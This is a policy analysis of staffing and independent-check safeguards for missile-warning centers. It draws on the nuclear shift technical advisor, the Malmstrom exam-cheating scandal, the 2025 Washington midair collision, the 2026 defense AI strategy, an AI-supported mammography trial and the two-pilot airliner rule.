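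More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. A supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift usually gets the credit. The crew had seen high temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve, a sign of the leak, but had explained them away.

Other crews could have made the same mistake. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan describes a 1977 event that began almost identically at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where he was shift supervisor. His crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core survived.

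### An engineer with nothing to operate

After the accident, several NRC studies concluded that crews had to get better at recognizing and diagnosing abnormal events. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), by Doane, then the NRC's top staff official, traces the advisor position to a recommendation in a July 1979 report, NUREG-0578. The NRC required every plant to fill the position by January 1, 1980. The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents.

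NUREG-0578 barred advisors from responsibility for "manipulation of controls or command of operations". The shift supervisor kept all authority and could have the advisor work in the control room or a nearby support center. One advisor could serve several reactors, and in 1981 the NRC described the position as available on call.

The NRC meant the arrangement to be temporary. In a letter to plants, it called the advisor the "preferable short-term method" and was open to alternatives. A second report, NUREG-0737 (1980), said plants might no longer need advisors once supervisors had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays. But the NRC never specified how much better these had to be, so it remained debatable for decades whether plants still needed the advisor.

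### Little authority, and nobody called

In an NRC record of workshops with 60 utility employees, participants described high turnover and heavy overtime, and suggested that crews might gain more from another senior operator than from a shift technical advisor. They valued engineering knowledge when it came with strong operating experience, but did not consider a degree essential.

Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside experts, also had doubts. In the committee's letter (ACRS, 1984), Jesse Ebersole wrote that some "green" advisors might meet every paper requirement and still do more harm than good in a control room. David Ward expected a separate engineer to act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency.

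Davis-Besse had another serious event on June 9, 1985. The plant was at 90 percent power when one of its two main feedwater pumps shut down at 1:35 a.m., according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Davis-Besse* (2005). The plant soon lost all the water that carried heat away from the reactor. *Summary of NUREG-1154*, a condensed version of the NRC's investigation, describes equipment failures, operator errors and extensive work by operators inside and outside the control room. The operators restored the water supply in time to prevent core damage.

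The NRC's *Issue 125* reports that neither the shift supervisor nor any other licensed operator asked the advisor for help. One reason was that the advisor was on call and not in the control room or immediately available. This crew knew it had lost feedwater and may have needed more people rather than a better diagnosis. But an on-call advisor would have been even less useful at Three Mile Island, because operators confident in a wrong diagnosis have no reason to call anyone.

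### One person in two jobs

In October 1985, the NRC's commissioners issued a policy statement that let one of the senior operators already required on each shift also serve as the advisor. The idea predated Davis-Besse, as the advisory committee had endorsed it in December 1982. The commissioners preferred the combined position but allowed plants to keep a separate advisor. In 1986, the NRC wrote to plants encouraging them to combine the two roles.

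Supporters of the combined position had two main reasons. Ward wanted the same person to have both engineering ability and authority, so that whoever understood the problem could act on it. The committee as a whole expected the position to bring higher pay and status, which would attract better people to control rooms.

Ebersole objected that the merger would remove an outside view, even if every senior operator had engineering training. He cited the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet into Washington's 14th Street bridge, which he thought a third person with a different perspective would have prevented. The example also shows the limits of his argument, because the copilot questioned the instrument readings several times during the takeoff run and the captain still continued.

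An advisor who is also a senior operator no longer meets the original condition of having nothing to operate or command, but the NRC continued to describe the advisor's assessment as independent. In 1989 its commissioners called the position "a worthwhile addition", and in 1993 its staff concluded that plants still needed it. Doane reports that every operating American power reactor had an advisor on shift in 2021, though many utilities used licensed senior operators for the job.

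### Did advisors improve diagnosis?

The most direct test took place in 1983 on a simulator of a General Electric boiling-water reactor. *Simulator experiments* (1984) reports that 16 two-person crews, eight of them with an advisor's help, each handled four simulated breakdowns. The advisor made no significant difference to the crews' overall performance. However, with so few crews, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one and a half standard deviations. The breakdowns were also ones that plants anticipated and had procedures for, whereas the NRC had created the advisor role mainly for unusual events.

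Later research suggests that the choice of event affects the results of simulator tests. The Halden Project, an international program in Norway, studies licensed crews in a simulated control room. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a study in which crews rated higher for thinking as a team diagnosed a complex accident faster (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and time taken). In a standard accident, the correlation was 0.01. A test that uses only standard accidents could therefore miss much of what a good advisor contributes.

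Another Halden study, with Swedish operators, found that an advisor helped in certain circumstances but did not improve crews' general performance. According to Bye, this was probably because supervisors gave the advisors tasks, and the advisors became ordinary team members. The advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room.

Halden then tested three locations for the advisor with five licensed crews, each of which ran six complex scenarios. The advisor sat beside the supervisor, at a separate desk in the same room, or in a separate room. From every location, the advisor could see the plant data and see and hear the crew. *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink* (Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen, 2024) reports that location did not affect the crews' performance, but experts who evaluated the sessions judged that advisors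 gave better independent advice from the separate room.

The researchers also looked for groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They observed it wherever the advisor was placed, though less often when the advisor was in the separate room. An earlier summary by Dennis Bley, a member of the NRC's advisory committee, says that groupthink did not occur in that arrangement. The researchers' own later account is better evidence, and it suggests that separating the advisor reduces groupthink but does not eliminate it.

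Halden's test of the advisor's location included no crews without an advisor, so it can't show whether an advisor in a separate room is better than none. The best case for the position comes from experience, which Bley describes in *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*. In incident reports from the nuclear navy, he often read of senior officers who were only watching and solved the problem with a hint to the crew. When the officers took over, "things often fell apart". He adds that a newcomer's question sometimes leads a crew to drop a mistaken belief, much as happened at Three Mile Island.

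Such stories are weak evidence of how often an observer helps, because people are more likely to remember a useful hint than a useless or distracting one. In one of Bley's own examples, a 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, operators failed to recognize that the reactor was cooling too fast, partly because the event resembled one they had practiced. Bley writes that every American crew includes an advisor, so Robinson's crew presumably had one and still missed the problem.

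### NuScale's crew of three

In 2020 NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, asked the NRC to approve a crew of three licensed operators for a plant with up to 12 reactors, where its previous plan had a crew of six that included an advisor. The NRC issued the approved version on June 2, 2021, and the agency's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* also lists the plan for the company's newer design. A company that builds such a plant must still apply for an exemption from the usual staffing rules.

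NuScale and the NRC's staff had several reasons. The reactors can stay safe for 72 hours without operator action after any accident in the main safety analysis. Software continuously tracks the critical safety functions, such as core cooling, that advisors at other plants check using many separate instruments. A second senior operator can help the supervisor, and the crew would have time to consult engineers elsewhere. NuScale also had a commercial interest in a smaller crew because it aimed to keep staff costs below the industry average, according to Reuters Events' *NuScale targets SMR staff costs below nuclear industry average*.

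Two crews of three passed tests in three demanding simulator scenarios. If both crews ran all three, six successes would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 percent. Each run included many tasks, so the tests are better evidence that three people can handle the workload, but they provide little evidence about whether three people would notice that they all had the same wrong idea.

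Bley accepted NuScale's plan because its operators can shut down a reactor that confuses them and let it cool by itself. But he thought the staff had answered concerns about workload and education without addressing independent observation. The second senior operator works at an operator's station and may share the supervisor's view of events. When the committee raised Halden's findings on groupthink, the staff replied that groupthink had caused no harm in the experiment. Bley called that luck and compared the staff's reasoning to NASA's before the Challenger accident, when managers took comfort because eroded O-rings had not yet failed.

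His committee also supported the plan, with cautions. In its *NuScale Topical Report* letter (2021), the ACRS said the approval could set "a strong precedent" and recommended adding independent engineers to the crew while each new plant started up. It warned that operators might trust the computer displays too much, and asked for drills in which the displays partly failed in confusing ways.

Halden's work supports that warning. In one experiment that Bye describes, software checked whether the plant met the conditions for each step of a procedure. The participants, unlicensed operators at a training center, noticed when the software wrongly reported that a condition was not met, but not when it wrongly reported that one was. In a follow-up at a real plant's simulator, a crew caught the second kind of error too, because its rules and training required it to check everything. NuScale's operators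 might do the same, but replacing an advisor with a display still leaves one fewer person to notice when the display is wrong.

### Engineering expertise under Part 53

The NRC has since written a more flexible version of the requirement into its rules for advanced reactors. The commissioners approved the new licensing framework, 10 CFR Part 53, on March 26, 2026, and published it four days later, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. It took effect in late April, but companies can still use the older rules.

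The staffing plan for a plant licensed under Part 53 must describe how engineering expertise will be available to the crew in all conditions, in case something happens that procedures and training do not cover (NRC guidance). The requirement keeps the advisor's purpose but does not require a separate person in the control room. An engineer available by telephone might be enough, which would bring back the weakness that Davis-Besse exposed.

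K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 also lets companies set the number of licensed operators by analysis, while plants under the older rules need exemptions to do so. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a further category for plants whose safety case relies on no human action, which can use operators who work under a general license instead of individual licenses. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh defending the new framework as "removing the friction in legacy frameworks". In his view, the old rules date from a time when engineers knew much less about the technology.

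Ebersole and Bley raised their objections through the advisory committee, which will soon review fewer proposals. On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced a rule that limits the committee's reviews to safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. Still, once several plants have dropped the advisor, the next request may no longer seem novel enough for the committee to review.

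### An advisor for a warning center

A warning center could give one officer on each shift the job that NUREG-0578 described for the shift technical advisor. The officer would send no reports and would have direct access to raw sensor data.

| Problem in nuclear plants | Rule for a warning center |
|---|---|
| The Davis-Besse advisor was on call, and nobody called | The advisor is always on watch and starts work at every alert without waiting for a request |
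| Supervisors used advisors as extra operators | Nobody may give the advisor another task during an alert |
| Advisors in the same room gave less independent advice | The advisor works in a separate room |
| Some advisors lacked operating experience | The advisor has already served as a shift commander |
| The supervisor could ignore the advice | The advisor's view has its own line in the warning report |

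The center would have to balance the advisor's independence against credibility with the crew. The US Department of Energy (1993) found that the most effective advisors regularly worked on shift with the same crew, which made them better informed and more credible. Working that closely could also lead advisors to share the crew's assumptions. A reasonable compromise is for the advisor to attend shift handovers and train with the crew, but sit apart from it during an alert.

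The advisor also needs to hear the crew to notice that it has settled on a mistaken idea, but listening would reveal the crew's conclusion. The advisor could therefore spend the first minute alone with the raw data, record an answer, and only then turn on the sound from the control room. The commander should remain in charge, and if Bley's naval experience is a guide, a question from the advisor such as "Which radar should have seen this by now?" would then probably help more than an instruction.

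A fresh observer would help less in a missile alert than at Three Mile Island, where one was useful even after two hours. An advisor already watching would have time to compare the sensors, as officers did in November 1979, but not to investigate an unfamiliar fault. In strategic warning, the advisor would have hours to question the analysts' assumptions.

Reactor crews also get better feedback than warning crews. They can test a diagnosis by opening a valve and watching how the pressure responds. A warning crew can't act on the missile to test its diagnosis, so it must wait for data from another sensor. An enemy may also be trying to deceive the crew.

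The NRC's reasons for letting NuScale drop the advisor do not apply to a warning center either. If NuScale's operators don't understand what a reactor is doing, they can put it into a safe state and take hours to find out what went wrong. A warning crew has neither a safe default nor extra time, so better displays alone would not justify removing its advisor.

A center should test the position before making it permanent, since each post needs enough qualified people to fill it around the clock. It could run simulated alerts on the isolated practice system, assign an advisor to half of them at random, and include strange events as well as standard ones. If crews correctly diagnose 60 percent of the strange events without an advisor, the center would need about 160 strange events in total to have a good chance of detecting an improvement to 80 percent. That would take eight months at 20 a month.

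## Does a minimum staffing level guarantee judgment?

A minimum staffing level keeps every post on a watch filled, so that an advisor, for example, is there to question the crew's conclusion when an alarm comes. But the people in those posts can still be tired, poorly trained or afraid to admit a mistake. From 2011 to 2013, the US Air Force kept its nuclear launch centers in Montana crewed around the clock while about four in ten of the launch officers there were cheating on their exams or knew of cheating and didn't report it.

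### What one seat costs

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. After weekends, leave and sickness, one person works about 1,700 hours, so each seat needs more than five people even if they do nothing but stand watch. Training and turnover raise the number. The table assumes that each person spends one week in six in training and needs four months to qualify at the start of a three-year posting.

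| What the calculation includes | People needed per seat |
|---|---|
| Watch hours only | 5.2 |
| Watch hours and regular training | 6.2 |
| Watch hours, regular training and new arrivals | 7.0 |

On these assumptions, a crew of five needs about 35 people, and adding an advisor brings the total to 42. If each person costs $150,000 a year, each seat costs about $1 million a year.

A staff shortage can do a lot of damage even when every seat is filled. If a tenth of the qualified people leave and the center still fills every watch, each person who remains must stand about 157 more hours of watch a year. If those hours come out of the 283 that the table allows for training, training falls by more than half. An inspector who counted only the people in the watch room would find nothing wrong, though the officers would soon have less practice with raw data.

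### What is public about warning crews

Mission Delta 4, which runs the American warning satellites and radars, has about 1,200 people. At seven people per seat, they could fill about 170 seats around the clock if they all stood watch. But many maintain equipment, train others or manage units, so the real number must be much lower, and those seats are spread across sites from Greenland to California.

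Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) requires the squadrons to provide continuous warning and makes their commanders responsible for "optimal manpower utilization". It sets no minimum crew size and no limit on hours. More detailed crew rules may set these limits, but actual crew sizes and vacancy rates do not appear to be public.

The directive shows where extra people could come from. A reserve squadron works alongside the main satellite squadron at Buckley, and the Alaska Air National Guard supplies operators for the radar at Clear. The directive also shows how one person can end up with several duties. The officer who commands the radar squadron on Cape Cod also commands the installation and is responsible for its security.

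The Space Force was still rebuilding its civilian workforce a year after the government-wide personnel cuts of 2025, according to *Space Force must continue to rebuild civilian personnel staff after cuts* (Stassis, 2026). Uniformed crews probably stand most of the warning watches, so a civilian shortage is more likely to hurt the engineering, purchasing and training that support them. No public figures show how many of the lost posts supported missile warning.

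### How the missile force lost people and status

Much more is known about the officers who would launch the missiles. Their working lives are similar to those of warning crews, although they do not assess warnings. In both jobs, small crews of mostly young officers keep watch day and night for an event that has never happened. From 1993 to 2009, the Air Force put space and missile officers in a single career field.

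In *A year later*, Lowther (2015) describes what happened to the missile force after the Cold War. Lowther served on the team that investigated the cheating, which gave him unusual access but also ties to the service. In 1992 the Air Force abolished Strategic Air Command, which had given missile crews a clear purpose and high standing. The crews then came under commands that focused mainly on fighter aircraft and later on space. Officers who wanted promotion learned that "if you're not in space, you're not in the race". The number of missile wings fell from nine to three.

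Repeated staff cuts accompanied the loss of status. Launch centers must operate every hour of the year, so commanders could not cut positions by reducing operations. Instead, the cuts removed many of the mid-level officers who would have taught the lieutenants. The work of a four-person office that planned future missiles became an extra duty for one major. Crews drove up to three hours to their posts, often in vehicles with more than 200,000 miles on them.

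In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber without realizing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed. Several people were supposed to check the missiles, but none of them caught the mistake. Although this happened in the bomber force, the Air Force responded to it and to other failures in 2008 with much harder inspections of all its nuclear units. A former missile wing commander told Lowther that these inspections came when the missile crews were already stretched thin. The inspections gave the same people more work, even though overwork had partly caused the mistakes.

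The Air Force created Global Strike Command in 2009 to reunite the bombers and missiles, but in Lowther's view it did not provide enough money or people. A 2013 RAND study then drew attention to low morale among missile crews. That November, the press reported that the study had found signs of burnout, though from a small sample. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command, rejected the idea that missile duty was a dead-end career. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBMs and Nuclear Mission Perception*, he pointed out that 12 serving generals had come from the missile force. That may have meant little to a lieutenant deciding whether to stay. In a discussion group of 15 trainees, none wanted to be a missile officer.

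### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency exams. Agents investigating drug use had found test material on officers' phones. The count soon rose from 34 officers to 92 and then 100. The figures below come from the Defense Department's (2014) transcript of a March briefing.

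| Status in late March 2014 | Officers |
|---|---|
| Investigators confirmed cheating or failure to report it | 79 |
| Investigators did not confirm the allegation | 9 |
| Other cases, most of them still with criminal investigators | 12 |
| **Total implicated** | **100** |

Some accounts give the number as 91 officers, which covers only those whose cases Air Force commanders were handling. Criminal investigators still had the other nine cases. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting it, and five had known about the cheating but not reported it. The sharing lasted from November 2011 to November 2013, with four officers at its center.

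The Air Force removed nine leaders: the commander of the operations group and his deputy, four squadron commanders, two directors of operations and the officer in charge of evaluation standards. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating.

Headcount would not have given much warning of the cheating at Malmstrom. The base had 15 launch centers with two officers in each, and roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). That is more than six per seat, about what the earlier calculation calls for, though the comparison is rough because some of the 190 were probably instructors or staff and launch crews work 24-hour shifts. But investigators stressed a shortage of experienced officers between the squadron leaders and the crews.

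The officers cheated to score 100 percent, because commanders sometimes decided whom to promote on the scores alone. Wilson and Lowther both say that those who cheated could have reached the 90 percent pass mark unaided. Wilson told reporters that officers thought any error could end their careers.

Requiring perfection made the exam nearly useless as a measure of skill. Suppose a test has 30 questions and a good officer has a 97 percent chance of getting each one right. The officer will pass almost 99 percent of the time but get a perfect score only 40 percent of the time. The chance of 12 perfect scores in a year is about one in 58,000. A long run of perfect scores was therefore evidence that officers were getting help, or that the exam was so predictable they could memorize it. Commanders could not use the scores to find out who needed more training, and an officer who was unsure of a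 procedure had good reason to hide it.

After the scandal broke, nearly the whole missile force retook the exam. Of 472 officers, 95.6 percent passed, which a Pentagon spokesman called in line with past averages (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*). This supports the claim that most officers knew enough to pass, but it does not measure how well they would have handled a real emergency.

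It is less clear how much commanders knew. Investigators concluded that none of them knew about the specific cheating, but 60.2 percent of the missile officers surveyed agreed, at least to some extent, that squadron leaders were aware of improper behavior, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. Investigators also found evidence that instructors had taught trainees to expect help on tests at their first base, which makes it hard to believe the problem was confined to Malmstrom. Wilson said investigators had found no evidence of cheating elsewhere, but they had relied partly on asking crew members at the other bases to volunteer damaging information about themselves.

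Outside reviews can also miss this kind of problem. In April 2013, while the cheating was going on, a review assessed the missile force's performance positively. General Mark Welsh, the Air Force's chief of staff, wrote that the review had raised no concerns pointing to "a larger, hidden problem", PBS reports.

### What the Air Force changed, and whether it lasted

The Air Force interviewed 835 people at its missile bases and surveyed about 1,800 more. The resulting program made over 300 recommendations. According to Lowther, the Air Force had carried out or begun 98 percent of them within a year.

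Testing changed first. Monthly exams became pass/fail, and then an extra simulator session replaced them. Crews could make mistakes in that session without losing their qualification, so they had a reason to practice what they did badly. New officers would spend three years on crews and the next three as instructors or evaluators, so trainers would have more experience. Each missile squadron got back two mid-level officers to connect its leaders with the crews. Global Strike Command received funding for 1,102 more posts, including guards, technicians and maintenance staff as well as launch officers.

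Lowther saw a striking improvement when he returned to the bases after a year. But some experienced officers worried that later commanders would move the money and people elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War.

Later audits only partly answer this question. Two Pentagon reviews and a STRATCOM memorandum in 2014 led to 247 actions across the nuclear forces. GAO counted 199 still in progress in 2016. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) reports that the Pentagon had closed 165, or two-thirds, by May 2021. The Pentagon had been using surveys of unit morale to judge many of these actions, but GAO found the data unreliable because of entry errors, missing answers and low response rates. GAO also listed 4,636 funded posts and a further 527 unfilled ones for nuclear security forces at four Air Force bases.

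The Pentagon did not always solve a problem before closing the recommendation about it. A separate 2015 review found that NC3 lacked institutional programs for training and managing its people, among other weaknesses, and made 13 recommendations. By 2021 the Pentagon had closed eight. It wanted to close four more because its normal processes would continue the work, although some of the problems remained.

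Responsibility for oversight also passed from the group set up in 2014 to a second group in January 2021, and to a third by 2022. The Pentagon has since told its components to reassess their measures of progress every year, and GAO considers all four of its 2021 recommendations implemented.

It is hard to judge from this how launch crews are doing in 2026. GAO's 2021 audit looked most closely at guards, and a count of closed recommendations cannot show whether a lieutenant now feels safe admitting a mistake. The crews also face extra work. Air Force Global Strike Command (2025) told Congress that it was maintaining its current forces while bringing in new weapons. Some people must run the old system while others learn the new one, so a minimum staffing level that was adequate before may be too low until the change is complete.

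### Enough controllers, but one did two jobs

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, two jobs that are normally kept separate for part of the day.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains why investigators did not blame a shortage of controllers, even though the tower was below its staffing target. A supervisor and four controllers were on duty, which met federal requirements. The supervisor had enough people to separate the two jobs but chose not to.

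The controller told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He thought of asking for a separate helicopter controller but decided against it when one helicopter left. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was handling seven airplanes and five helicopters. An assistant was supposed to help him watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the collision alert sounded. The NTSB concluded that combining the jobs had reduced the controller's awareness of the traffic, and that a separate helicopter controller might have given the helicopter crew an earlier and more useful warning.

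The supervisor later said that there had been only one helicopter at a time. He had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor. Controllers were supposed to get a break after two hours, but the rule did not cover supervisors, who were responsible for noticing when others were overloaded. The NTSB judged that he was probably less alert as a result of his long shift without a guaranteed break.

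Some controllers preferred to combine the jobs because one person could see all the traffic and did not have to coordinate with a colleague. That argument is reasonable on a quiet night. But nobody could establish why the jobs had been combined that day, because in June 2024 the tower had stopped requiring staff to record the reason.

The overloaded position was only one of several causes. The NTSB also cited failures to evaluate helicopter routes and act on known risks, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, and the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet.

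### What a staffing rule should specify

A warning center's minimum staffing rule should count only people who have recently shown that they can do the job, including comparing raw sensor data. Otherwise, a commander who is short of people can meet the minimum by lowering the standard. The test should be pass/fail, and practice scores should stay out of promotion decisions, so that officers don't again have a reason to hide what they don't know.

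A minimum staffing rule should limit time at the console for everyone, including the shift commander. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people in a simulated control room took longer to notice complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on task. Giving each member of a five-person crew 20 minutes away from the console every two hours would require a sixth person on each shift, and so about seven more people on the payroll.

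The rule also has to list the duties that one person may not combine. During any alert, different people should send reports and check the raw data, for the same reason that the reactor advisor operated no equipment. On quiet shifts the commander could combine other jobs, but would have to record why and for how long. Those jobs should be separated again automatically when active tracks reach a set number, and any officer should be able to demand the separation sooner. At Washington, separating jobs depended on an overloaded controller asking for help or a tired supervisor noticing that the controller needed it.

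Officers need a reason to stay long enough to become good at the work and then teach it. The missile force's plan of three years on a crew followed by three as an instructor or evaluator is a sensible model. The Air Force would also have to promote people who followed it. If the best officers see that warning duty holds back their careers, the center will meet its minimum staffing level with people who are waiting to leave.

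Finally, the rule must cover what happens when too few people turn up, because this will be common. If each of five people has a 3 percent chance of being unexpectedly absent, 14 percent of shifts will be short. With two shifts a day, that is about 103 a year. Having one equally reliable person on call would cut this to about nine. If a shift is still short, the center could borrow a qualified officer from a reserve unit or pass some of its work to a backup center. It should also tell every command post that it is below its minimum, so that they know an expected check may be missing.

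Commanders must be able to report a shortage without damaging their careers. Otherwise, they will fill the position with someone unqualified or keep a tired officer on for another shift, and the records will show that the center always met its minimum. Inspectors should be suspicious of a perfect staffing record, as they should have been of a year of perfect exam scores.

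## Which safeguards last under pressure to save money and time?

A warning center can adopt a good staffing rule and lose it in the next budget. The record of other safeguards suggests that a rule lasts longer if it sets a definite number, if people notice when it lapses, and if an organized group has a reason to defend it. The rule requiring two pilots in an airliner meets all three conditions. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office was backed by law, but in 2025 it lost two-thirds of its civilian posts within about a month.

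### The pressures in 2026

The Congressional Budget Office's latest biennial estimate, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (2025), puts the cost of nuclear command, control, communications and early warning at $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, 32 percent more than the previous estimate. About half, $79 billion, would pay for modernization, including many more satellites to detect and track missiles. These figures are based on plans from March 2024 and leave out later changes.

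The Pentagon is not short of money overall. Arms Control Today's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* reports that the expected cost of buying a new type of nuclear cruise missile rose from $9.8 billion to $11.8 billion in two years. That $2 billion increase would pay to staff 100 seats around the clock for 20 years, at the earlier estimate of $1 million per seat per year. But Congress funds weapons and personnel separately, so a commander cannot simply spend missile money on more officers.

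Meanwhile, the Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank from over 793,000 in January 2025 to about 771,000 that September, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). The department approved about 53,200 applications to resign with several months' paid leave, and in 2025 it hired about 59,500 fewer people than in recent years. The law requires the Pentagon to analyze the effects on readiness, workload and other matters before it reduces planned civilian staffing, but GAO found that some parts of the department had not done this consistently.

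The new satellites will also produce more data for crews to assess. No published figure shows how fast the data are growing, but the Space Force already counts 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about one every seven minutes. If the new satellites doubled that number, crews of the same size would face one about every three and a half minutes.

The strongest pressure for speed comes from the Pentagon's leaders. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, describes military AI in its January 9 AI strategy as a race in which "speed wins", and wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that don't meaningfully use AI face a budget review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as testing requirements as "operational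 risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

The published strategy does not mention nuclear weapons, and nuclear forces have their own safety rules. But it is addressed to all the combatant commands, including STRATCOM. Several safeguards for a warning center would conflict with it, such as practicing without AI or keeping one cell on an older version of a program for several weeks.

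Competition with China and Russia adds pressure to modernize quickly. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) points to China's growing arsenal, Russia's hypersonic weapons, and both countries' anti-satellite weapons. But independent checks also become more valuable when an enemy can blind or deceive sensors. Hays wants nuclear safety to remain non-negotiable during modernization and warns that too many organizations share responsibility for nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

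### How the safeguards compare

The table estimates costs for one center with a crew of five, using the earlier assumptions of $1 million a year for each seat and $150,000 for each analyst who works ordinary hours. The legal column covers the United States. The last two columns are judgments, since nobody has measured how long these safeguards last.

| Safeguard | Legal force | Yearly cost | Time added in an alert | Would anyone notice a lapse? | Organized defenders |
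|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of sensor | Military procedure | Part of the $6.7 billion early-warning budget for 2025 | Up to 15 minutes if commanders wait for radar | Yes, commands rate sensor coverage | Contractors and the units that run the sensors |
| Separate display of raw data | No public rule | Equipment and upkeep, no public figure | About 1 minute | Perhaps only when the main display fails | None |
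| Second center with its own software | No public rule | $5 million plus software | About 10 seconds to hear its view | Yes, if the report shows a missing assessment | Its own staff |
| Parallel cell for strategic warning | No public rule | $0.6 million | None | Only if leaders expect its report | None |
| Alternative analysis | Statute, "as appropriate" | Depends on the director | None | Partly, through yearly reviews | Congressional committees |
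| Separate lines in the warning report | No public rule | Close to zero | A few seconds per center | Yes, a line would be blank | None |
| Written dissent channel | Agency rules | Staff time for replies | None | Only if the agency publishes figures | Unions and watchdog groups |
| Re-derivation | No public rule | $1 million | None if the alarm goes out first | No, unless the system locks and logs answers | None |
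| Practice with raw data | No public rule | $0.4 million | None | Not until scores fall | None |
| Independent advisor | No public rule | $1 million | Up to 1 minute, while others work | An empty chair, yes; extra duties, probably not | None |
| Staffing floor | No public minimum | $5 million for five seats | None | Yes, unless unqualified people fill the seats | None |

An advisor, a re-derivation console, practice sessions and a strategic cell would together cost about $3 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of the $14.1 billion that CBO projected for command, control, communications and early warning in 2025. Finding the roughly 21 additional trained people they require would be harder than finding the money.

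A low price does little to protect a safeguard. Using two types of sensor is by far the most expensive safeguard in the table, but it is probably the most secure, because companies and military units depend on the satellites and radars. Re-derivation may be the most likely to disappear, because a tired officer can look at the machine's answer first, save a few minutes and leave a record that looks normal. Merging the reactor advisor's role with other duties caused a similar loss, since someone still held the position but no longer had to stay separate from the crew.

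### Mammography: AI replaces a second reader

In many European screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram, much like a parallel cell. This takes a lot of scarce expert time. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could do part of the work, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

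The trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
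| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading did not increase false alarms, and interim results showed that it cut reading work by 44 percent. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. Even so, the case for removing the second reader from most mammograms is strong, because AI-supported reading found more cancers and the researchers measured both false alarms and misses. They could count misses because many missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening.

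In the trial, a radiologist still looked at every image and a second one looked at the riskiest, but images that the AI rated as low-risk no longer got a second opinion. If a software update made the AI overlook one rare type of cancer, the only radiologist to see the image would already know the AI's reassuring score. A trial of one AI program cannot show how often that will happen, so clinics need to keep counting missed cancers after they adopt the system.

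In routine missile tracking, crews often learn later which tracks were real launches, so a center could test whether software can safely take over some second reviews. It could not use the same method to justify removing a human judge from the assessment of a nuclear attack, because it would have no real attacks to test the software against.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

The minimum crew of an airliner has fallen before. Many early jets had a flight engineer who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. By the early 1980s, automation could do most of this work, and in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly a new generation of jets. Pilots' unions had fought the change, but two-person crews became standard and airline safety continued to improve.

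Manufacturers and some airlines later proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea and of flights with only one pilot on board. In 2025, EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could show that reduced crews would be as safe as two pilots. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing. A pilot woken in an emergency might need time before they could think clearly, and the two would no longer check each other's actions throughout the flight. EASA turned to technology that could help two pilots.

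The two-pilot rule has lasted in large part because supporters of smaller crews had to show that these would be equally safe, while opponents did not have to prove that they would cause accidents. The rule also sets a number that any inspector can check, and pilots' unions around the world campaign to keep it. The unions have jobs to protect as well as passengers, so their success is not evidence that two is the right number. EASA's study also did not show that every future single-pilot aircraft would be unsafe.

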